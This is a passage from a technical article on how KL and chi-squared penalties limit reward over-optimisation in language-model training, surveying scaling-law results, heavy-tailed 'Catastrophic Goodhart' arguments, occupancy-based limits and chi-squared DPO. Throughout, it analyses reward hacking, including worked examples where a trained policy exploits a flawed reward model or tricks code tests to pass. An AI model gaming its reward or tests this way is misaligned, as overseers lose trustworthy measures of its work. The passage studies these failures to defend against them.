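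The penalty therefore works when hacks are rare enough to offset their higher score. The hack becomes as common as the ordinary answer when $\Delta/\beta$ equals the logarithm of how many times rarer it was initially. This happens at $\beta \approx 0.59$ in the original example and $\beta \approx 0.19$ in the new one. Making the hack about a million times rarer lets designers reduce $\beta$ by only a factor of three, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of rarity.

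### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out in 2022 that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model serves as the prior, the belief about good replies before seeing any scores. The factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. Training with a KL penalty then amounts to searching for the network closest to this updated belief.

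This reading explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, even if the reward is perfect. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. Someone solving a maze may need only the shortest route, and designers who want varied stories could include variety in the reward. The case for a prior is stronger when the reward is flawed, because a prior learned from human writing already rules out most strings a reward model can't score reliably.

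The analogy doesn't make the scores reliable evidence, though. At $\beta = 1$, the hack's score counts as evidence about 55 times as strong as the ordinary answer's. Someone who knew how reward models fail would be more suspicious of a score the more extraordinary it was, but the formula always gives a higher score more weight.

### Estimating the penalty token by token

A language model has far too many possible replies for developers to compute the KL divergence exactly, so they estimate it from samples. The trained model writes a reply, and both models then compute the probability of each token in it, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before. At token $t$ the difference is

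$$k_t \;=\; \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The sum of these differences is the log ratio of the whole reply, and its average over many replies is the KL divergence. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training usually adds the reward model's score at the end of the reply but subtracts $\beta k_t$ at every token.

Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, one drastic change and many slight ones can produce the same total. If the reference model gives a token one chance in a million and the trained model makes it nearly certain, that token adds 13.8 nats. A thousand tokens that each became 2% more likely add about 20 nats together. A harmless shift in tone across a long reply can therefore add more to the penalty than one very unusual step.

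Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that some common implementations don't optimise the objective above. They compared two estimates of the divergence, $k_t$ and $e^{-k_t} - 1 + k_t$. The second has the same average but varies less from sample to sample. Developers can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss that the software differentiates. Of these four options, only subtracting $k_t$ from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. When $k_t$ is added to the loss, the term's average gradient is zero, so it adds noise to training but no penalty.

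GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores a group of replies to each prompt against one another, puts the second estimate in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this is equivalent to penalising the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, at each token. Training stayed stable, but with $\beta = 0.05$ the correct version's accuracy on mathematics problems was higher, by 6% in relative terms for one 7-billion-parameter model and 16% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

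Those experiments measured accuracy, but the reversal also matters for safety. Suppose training raises one token's probability from one in a billion to 10% and shrinks the rest in proportion. The ordinary KL divergence is 1.75 nats, while the reversed one is only 0.11. The reversed divergence mainly penalizes a policy for making the reference model's common outputs rare, so it gives much weaker protection against a rare hack becoming common.

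Many implementations also clip the penalty. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats clipping as a separate source of error, alongside limited sampling and the reward model's mistakes. Clipping large values weakens the penalty on the replies that are least likely under the reference model.

### Over-optimisation as a function of distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the best-known measurements of what happens as a policy moves away from its reference model. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called its score the gold reward and treated it as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million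 to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

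with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, and gets back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

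Larger proxy reward models delayed the fall in gold reward. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty because it had helped less than they hoped. When they varied its strength, a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference model, but the gold reward was the same as an unpenalised run's at that distance. They compared the effect to early stopping, which means ending training before the reward model's errors start to lower the gold reward.

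As the mathematics predicts, at a given divergence the penalty raised the *proxy* reward, but it didn't raise the gold reward. A penalty that acts like early stopping still prevents over-optimisation, but only if designers work out where to stop. Gao and colleagues warned that the finding could be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits how fast a policy changes from one update to the next, which made the divergence grow more slowly even without an explicit penalty.

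"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also argues that KL divergence is an unreliable measure of optimisation. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a safe number of nats for one method may be too many or too few for another. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy reward or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour greatly while barely increasing the divergence. The models in the paper were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the curves might not hold for models that could.

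### What later work confirmed

The same rise and fall appears in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as that formula, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

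Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its model, the true rewards of different replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The paper proves that a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can improve the average true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Two nats therefore allow a gain of at most two standard deviations, and eight nats allow at most four. With $M$ comparisons, the gain also can't exceed a limit that grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$. The divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a thousand times as many comparisons justifies about seven more nats.

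Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward followed the predicted curve closely for proxies of three sizes, under both best-of-n and a direct approximation of $\pi^*$ that reweighted 8,192 sampled replies. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth with data is better established than the square root in the predicted curve. They didn't train any policies on the proxies. A normal distribution also doesn't account for rare, disastrously bad replies.

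### Errors with heavy tails

The penalty can fail at extreme scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into the true reward plus an error, and examined how the error behaves at its extremes. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. City sizes and financial returns are often modelled as heavy-tailed. A normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

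They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $t$ is $t^{-2}$, for any $t$ above 1. Under the reference model, the error exceeds a million once in $10^{12}$ replies. Now let a policy produce such replies once in 100,000 and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least $10^{-5} \times 10^{6} = 10$ to the mean proxy reward. The divergence is

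$$10^{-5}\,\ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}} \;+\; (1-10^{-5})\,\ln\frac{1-10^{-5}}{1-10^{-12}} \;\approx\; 0.00015 \text{ nats}.$$

If the error were normally distributed, the same 0.00015 nats could raise its mean by at most 0.017 standard deviations.

Further into the tail, the policy can achieve the same gain with even less KL divergence. A policy that scores above a billion once in a hundred million replies also gains at least 10 on average, with a divergence of about 0.0000002 nats. For each such reply, the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, and in a heavy tail the score grows much faster than that logarithm. The formula for the optimum also fails because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no coefficient, however large, gives a well-defined best policy.

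"Catastrophic" here doesn't necessarily mean that true reward falls. In this construction, the policy behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time. If true reward is light-tailed, its average ends up no higher than the reference model's, so all the apparent progress is false. The assumptions also allow true reward to fall, which would happen if the replies with extreme errors also did extreme harm.

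The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such a policy, only that one exists. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greatest when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some RLHF systems do by adjusting $\beta$ during training. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it hacks, and how extreme its hacks are. More extreme hacks use up more of the allowed divergence, so the policy must hack less often or give up some quality. Once hacks provide most of the proxy reward, the policy loses less of that reward by giving up quality than by hacking less often.

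### When the penalty is enough

If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes expected true reward grow without bound. For example, suppose both are normally distributed under the reference model, with variance 1 for true reward and 4 for the error. The optimal policy shifts each mean by its variance divided by $\beta$, so at $\beta = 1$ true reward rises by 1 and the error by 4. Only a fifth of the apparent gain is real, but true reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls, so over-optimisation never sets in.

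Real reward models show over-optimisation, so at least one of the assumptions must fail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is the one that fails. An answer that a reward model greatly overrates may get its high score from features that make it worse, such as padding or false confidence. The hack in the four-answer example fits this pattern because it has both the largest error and the lowest true reward.

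The assumption that error is independent of quality is also hard to relax. The error could average zero at every level of quality but vary widely among mediocre answers and vanish among excellent ones. Selecting for very high scores would then yield mostly mediocre answers with large positive errors, and true reward would stop improving no matter how strict the selection.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did a smaller reward model's scores for random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. Because sampling gives little information about the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible.

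The search found a sequence that scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the chat model's own text. But the chat model was very unlikely to write it, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain only 0.026 in average score. With the same divergence, best-of-n could pick the best of about 1.7 million samples. A KL penalty would therefore have made it pointless to exploit this flaw in the reward model. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, so it could have missed a more rewarding flaw.

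Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found heavier-tailed rewards in a later attack, described in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a policy to send token strings directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, without the prompt, and rewarded it for high scores. Under a KL penalty, the score kept rising, while a second reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. They saw the same pattern in ordinary dialogue training after artificially making the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth power or higher. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences, which penalize large probability ratios more heavily, avoided the decline in both settings.

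These experiments support the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the tails. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 throughout. At equal coefficients, a higher-order Rényi penalty is stronger, so some of the added stability may come just from the stronger penalty. Raising rewards to a high power also changes their scale, which can make a fixed KL penalty weaker relative to the reward.

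### Bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues' theorem suggests a simple precaution, which is to bound the reward. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't make any output more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. A KL penalty with a bounded reward therefore limits this ratio, as a quantilizer does, but the limit is loose, at about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

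In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested bounded rewards on a language model with 2 billion parameters. They passed the difference between a reply's score and a reference reply's score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. After one pass through the training data, the resulting policy won 71% of comparisons with its starting point, as scored by a judge model and corrected for length. When they trained on the raw score instead, the policy won 0.1%.

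The bound on the reward has to be fixed. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean ended with a 0% win rate, probably because that ceiling rises with the scores. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. This is consistent with the early-stopping account, but it doesn't show whether the penalty works better than stopping training sooner.

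A sigmoid also helps in the four-answer example, but only slightly. With the ordinary answer as the reference reply, the hack's advantage over it falls from four times the good answer's advantage to about twice. The best true reward across all values of $\beta$ rises from 1.094 to 1.157. A bound limits how much an extreme score can count, but a hack can still benefit from a high score within the bound.

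Bounding the reward also has a drawback where extreme outcomes really occur. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so if designers clip the agent's reward, it has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### The penalty in training reasoning models

Since 2025, much reinforcement learning for language models has used *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Developers now differ in how they use the KL penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a fixed reference model as the common choice for limiting over-optimisation of a reward model, but notes that several recipes update the reference during training and others use no penalty. Developers who keep the penalty often make it weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce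 What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical coefficient with verifiable rewards and uses a coefficient of 1 as a severe stress test.

Some developers drop the penalty, for several reasons. Learning to reason at length changes a model a lot, so keeping it close to its starting point may hinder that learning. The penalty also discourages exploration and requires a second model to process every reply. A program that compares final answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less over-optimisation to prevent when such a program supplies the reward.

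The measured effects of the KL penalty vary. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found only small differences in accuracy when it removed the penalty from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty, but its reasoning later got worse, and it did worse on general tests. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found the penalty essential when training a model with a trillion parameters, because without it the variety of the model's outputs collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty steadied training when the replies came from an out-of-date copy of the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty through a long training run, and suggests that the case for removing it often applies to models not previously trained on worked examples.

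Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy and stable training. It doesn't show whether the penalty reduces cheating, which is the question for safety. A policy may also stay somewhat close to the reference model without a penalty. Lambert cites research by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to reach solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting point. But a policy can seriously hack its reward even when the divergence is small, as the heavy-tailed example showed.

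With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of every passing reply by the same factor, so passing replies keep their relative frequencies. Suppose the reference model solves a coding problem honestly 10% of the time and tricks the tests 0.1% of the time. At $\beta = 0.04$, the optimal policy passes almost always and cheats in only 1% of its replies. On a harder problem that the reference model solves honestly once in 100,000 attempts, with the same rate of trickery, the optimal policy cheats 99% of the time. With no penalty, honest and dishonest passes score equally, and the outcome depends on what training happens to reinforce. The penalty therefore protects against cheating mainly on problems within the reference model's reach.

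Updating the reference model weakens even that protection over time. *Scaling Up RL* resets the reference to a recent version of the policy because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate and learning stalls. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, $k$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ end at the same policy as one round with coefficient $\beta/k$. In the four-answer example, $\beta = 4$ is the safest setting in the table for a single round, but eight rounds lead to the policy for $\beta = 0.5$, which gives the hack 65% of the time.

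Real training doesn't follow this ideal exactly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets gave better results than a coefficient that shrank on the matching schedule. Its explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has so far been accurate. This depends on the policy still being in such a region at the time of the reset. If the policy has already begun to hack, the new reference model will include the hack, and the penalty will make it harder to train away.

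## Chi-squared penalties and limits on the states visited

A KL penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference model, so an output made 1,000 times more likely counts as only 6.9. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing the ratio itself, using the chi-squared divergence, so that the same output counts as 1,000. For agents that act over many steps, they also propose comparing how often the two policies visit each state, and not only which actions the policies choose there.

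### Charging for the ratio itself

For a single prompt, the new objective is the mean proxy reward minus $\beta\chi^2$. Written in terms of the ratio $w(y)$, it is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big[\,w(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,w(y)^2\,\big] + \beta.$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve this sum. So $r(y) - 2\beta w(y)$ must have the same value, $c$, for every output the policy still gives. This means that

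$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(y) - c}{2\beta}\right),$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio rises in a straight line with the proxy reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. Outputs that score below $c$ get probability zero.

In the four-answer example, the optimal policies are as follows.

| $\beta$ | How often it gives the hack | Average ratio | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
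|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 3.61 | 1.62 | 1.32 |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 10.9 | 2.12 | 1.52 |
| 0.01 | 15.8% | 32.3 | 2.48 | 0.10 |

With the chi-squared penalty, the true reward peaks at about 1.53, when $\beta$ is just above 0.05. That is well above the KL penalty's best of 1.094, but below what a quantilizer or best-of-n achieved. At $\beta = 0.1$, the good answer becomes 5.5 times as likely and the hack 20.5 times, so the hack's larger score gives it less than four times the good answer's boost. The penalty still has to be strong enough, since at $\beta = 0.01$ the policy is much worse than the reference model.

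The difference grows if the hack is rarer. When the reference model gives the hack one time in a billion, the best true reward is about 2.0 under a KL penalty and 3.98 under a chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty does better because the novel answer is a thousand times more common than the hack, and under a linear rule the hack's slightly higher score can't make up for that.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula also implies that no output becomes more than $1 + 1/(2\beta)$ times as likely as under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$ that limit is 6, while the limit under a KL penalty is about 22,000. The same $\beta$ is therefore not equally strict under the two penalties, which matters when researchers compare them at equal weights.

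### Small changes that add up

A policy can choose nearly the same actions as the reference policy and still lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues showed this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy chooses the insulin dose at each step. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy gives the most weight to the cost of insulin. One trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares how often the patient is at each glucose level under the two policies detects this change, while one that compares doses barely does.

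They also prove that for almost any penalty on the difference between action distributions, averaged over time, there is some environment where a policy beats the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true reward.

Their proof uses an agent that starts in a good state and has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad one. The proxy ranks the bad state above the good one, but it still correlates with the true reward overall because the two rewards match on other states that the agent's choices can't affect. Suppose the chance of moving is 1% per step under the reference policy and 2% under the trained one, with a discount factor of 0.99. The policies differ by only 0.004 nats per step in the good state, but the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states rises from a half to two-thirds. The environment in the proof is constructed after the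 penalty is set, so designers who know how long their agent will run could avoid this particular failure with a stronger penalty.

The two kinds of limit are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply. With the KL divergence, they are equivalent even when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once developers train language models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

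### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

How strong should the penalty be? The answer in *Correlated Proxies* depends on how good the proxy is on familiar behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy if, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, its correlation with the true reward is positive:

$$\rho \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\frac{R_{\text{proxy}} - J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}\cdot\frac{R_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right] \;>\; 0.$$

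Here $J$ is the reference policy's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under that policy. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in states the reference policy never visits. The definition also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $\rho$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

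The main theorem turns this correlation into a lower bound on improvement. Let $\Delta$ be the trained policy's mean reward minus the reference policy's, and let $\chi^2$ be the divergence between their occupancy measures. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\,\right).$$

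The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. The second is the most that the proxy's errors could have contributed to that gain. The second term is small if the proxy is accurate ($\rho$ near 1) or if the policy is still close to the reference model ($\chi^2$ near 0).

The proof standardises both rewards and isolates the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy, that part has mean zero and variance $1-\rho^2$. If the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference is $\chi^2$, the mean of that part can shift by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the largest value the bound can take grows with the correlation $\rho$, even though the factor $1/\rho$ seems to favour a poor proxy.

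In the four-answer example, $\rho$ is 0.31. For the policy at $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.118, and it actually rises by 0.230.

Maximising the right-hand side amounts to maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The reference policy scores zero on the bound, so a policy that actually maximises the bound scores at least zero and can't have a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the four-answer example, this choice of $\lambda$ gives a true reward of 1.51, close to the highest any chi-squared penalty can achieve.

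The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. For every $\rho$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy could raise both rewards without leaving familiar states, but the bound never exceeds zero. They therefore suggest checking the bound after training, since a positive value means that true reward has risen.

Designers can't prove anything with that check unless they have a trustworthy value of $\rho$. The proxy gain, measured in standard deviations, can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so at $\rho = 0.31$ the bound is positive only if a policy achieves more than 95% of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the reference model.

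Estimating $\rho$ from a sample is also risky when the hack is rare. Suppose the designers in the four-answer example carefully judge 500 of the reference model's answers. There is a 61% chance that none of them is the hack. In that case, the proxy matches the true reward exactly on every answer in the sample, so the designers would estimate a correlation of 1, set the penalty to zero and get a policy that always hacks.

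### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Nobody can calculate how often a policy visits each state in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. If equal-sized samples contain a certain state nine times as often under the trained policy, the best possible discriminator gives nine-to-one odds that the state came from the trained policy, and those odds equal the ratio. The method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts a multiple of the estimated ratio from the proxy reward at each step, improves the policy on this adjusted reward, and then updates the discriminator.

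The estimates can become extremely large, so the method clips the adjustment to the reward and drops the top and bottom 1% when averaging. Without clipping, training crashed with numerical errors. Making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. But the theory requires the penalty to grow without limit for the most unfamiliar states, and clipping prevents this.

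### Results in five environments

The tests cover the motorway merge, the insulin simulator and three other tasks. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The chatbot test trains a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the "true" reward.

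The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best penalty weight for each method. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Task | No limit | Reference policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Best occupancy limit | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
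| Insulin | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | none |

Every limit prevented the disastrous results of training without one. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, limiting actions gave almost the same results as the reference policy, while limiting occupancy gave better ones. The improvement was clearest in the insulin task, where the occupancy limit recovered most of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, results stayed far below those from training on the true reward, which suggests that the occupancy limit also ruled out much better policies.

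The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker than the evidence for penalizing changes in the states visited rather than in actions. The best result in the pandemic task came from a KL penalty on states, and in two of the other tasks, KL slightly outperformed chi-squared when the penalty was on actions. In the chatbot test, chi-squared led by only 0.13 points.

Chi-squared looked more reliable than KL in the chatbot test. It beat the reference model at every weight from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the best setting of each with the starting model. Chi-squared won 52% to 54% of comparisons on all five seeds, while KL's win rate ranged from 12% to 54% because one run hacked its reward.

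However, that comparison may not be with an ordinary KL penalty. The chatbot code adds its penalty to the training loss, and Shah and colleagues later showed that the formula it uses there penalises, on average, the reversed divergence, which does little against a rare hack. The chi-squared formula contains the same reversed term plus a real chi-squared penalty, so the test shows that adding the chi-squared part helped, but not how chi-squared compares with a correctly applied KL penalty.

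The choice of penalty weight affects all of these results. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weight by looking at the true reward, which real designers can't do. In the traffic environment, using a quarter of the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions lowered the median true reward from −1.15 to −54.35.

Setting $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ tests the theory more fairly, because it is at least as strict as the theorem requires at any correlation. At that setting, training with the same limit still beat the reference policy in traffic (−1.85), the pandemic (−12.20) and the tomato task (7.99). With insulin it scored −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6. A stricter penalty should bring a policy closer to the reference, so this failure probably comes from unstable training or poor ratio estimates rather than from a flaw in the theorem.

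### A sharper bound and a criticism of the tests

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object to this use of the true reward and call ORPO's worst-case guarantee weak. They ask which true reward would be worst for a given policy, out of all those that have correlation $\rho$ with the proxy. The answer has an exact formula. With $g = \Delta_{\text{proxy}}/\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$, it gives

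$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \rho\,g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

Because this is the actual worst case, the correlation alone cannot give a better bound. For the four-answer policy at $\beta = 0.1$, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.230, which equals the true gain and is about twice what the earlier theorem guaranteed. The new bound still requires a value for $\rho$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best one. They trained policies with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score.

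They also found that ORPO policies sometimes visited states and actions the reference policy never reached. Neither theorem covers such policies, because the chi-squared divergence is then infinite and the true reward there could be anything. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the discriminator, which got only a few updates in each round and so underestimated how unusual these states were. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the visits. Accurate estimates require many samples, however. In their analysis, the part of the error bound that depends on sample size shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

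In the same five environments, policies trained on the new bound had a competitive true reward and better worst-case scores than ORPO. Much of this is expected, because the new method maximises the worst-case score. The scores also exclude any run that entered states the reference policy never visits. Liu and colleagues report the time spent in those states separately. The discriminator found no such states in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but they note that it may have missed them.

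A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. It then identifies the weights that would hurt the policy most, which could help designers repair the proxy. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature the designers had left out, and such omissions are a common cause of reward hacking.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

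Developers often train language models on a fixed collection of human choices between pairs of replies. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. At the KL optimum, a reply's reward equals $\beta \ln w$ plus a constant, so DPO can use the policy's own probabilities in place of the rewards. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) changes one line of this method, replacing $\ln w$ with $w + \ln w$. The extra $w$ comes from a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared policy gives some replies zero probability, so their rewards can't be recovered from the policy.

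This change gives the method a guarantee about coverage. For any comparator policy, let $C$ be its average ratio to the reference model that wrote the replies. With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen $\beta$, the trained policy falls short of the comparator by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$. The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given accuracy is therefore proportional to $C$. In the four-answer example, compared with a policy that always gives the ordinary answer, the guarantee requires about nine times as many comparisons for one that always gives the good answer and about 900,000 times as many for one that always gives the novel answer.

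The performance of DPO depends instead on the *worst-covered* policy that training could produce, even if a well-covered one would be good enough. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have probability $1/(2n)$, and one has a reward of 1 while the other has a reward of 0. The remaining answer also has a reward of 0. The data has a fair chance of containing neither rare answer, and the learner may then guess wrongly which of the two is good.

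Suppose $n = 1{,}000$ and the learner guesses wrongly. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.072$, the policy gives the bad rare answer half the time. A stronger KL penalty lowers that probability but leaves more on the other worthless answer, so the KL policy gives the safe answer at most about 94% of the time. With the combined penalty at $\beta = 0.032$, the policy gives the safe answer 99% of the time.

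The guarantee assumes that the class of models includes the optimal policy under the combined penalty, that the rewards implied by the policies are bounded, and that human choices follow from a single score for each reply. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C$, which designers don't know, and using a safe default value for $\beta$ replaces $\sqrt{C}$ with $C$ in the guarantee.

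They tested the method on summaries of online posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model, three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

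The two methods performed about equally at the usual setting for DPO (first row). With a weak penalty or long training, DPO collapsed, while the new method degraded much less. Part of this difference comes from comparing the methods at equal $\beta$. Adding a chi-squared term makes the total penalty stronger, and the resulting policies did stay closer to the reference model. The results are good evidence that a badly chosen penalty weight does less damage with the chi-squared term, but they give little reason to expect that a developer who can already tune DPO well would get better summaries by adding it.

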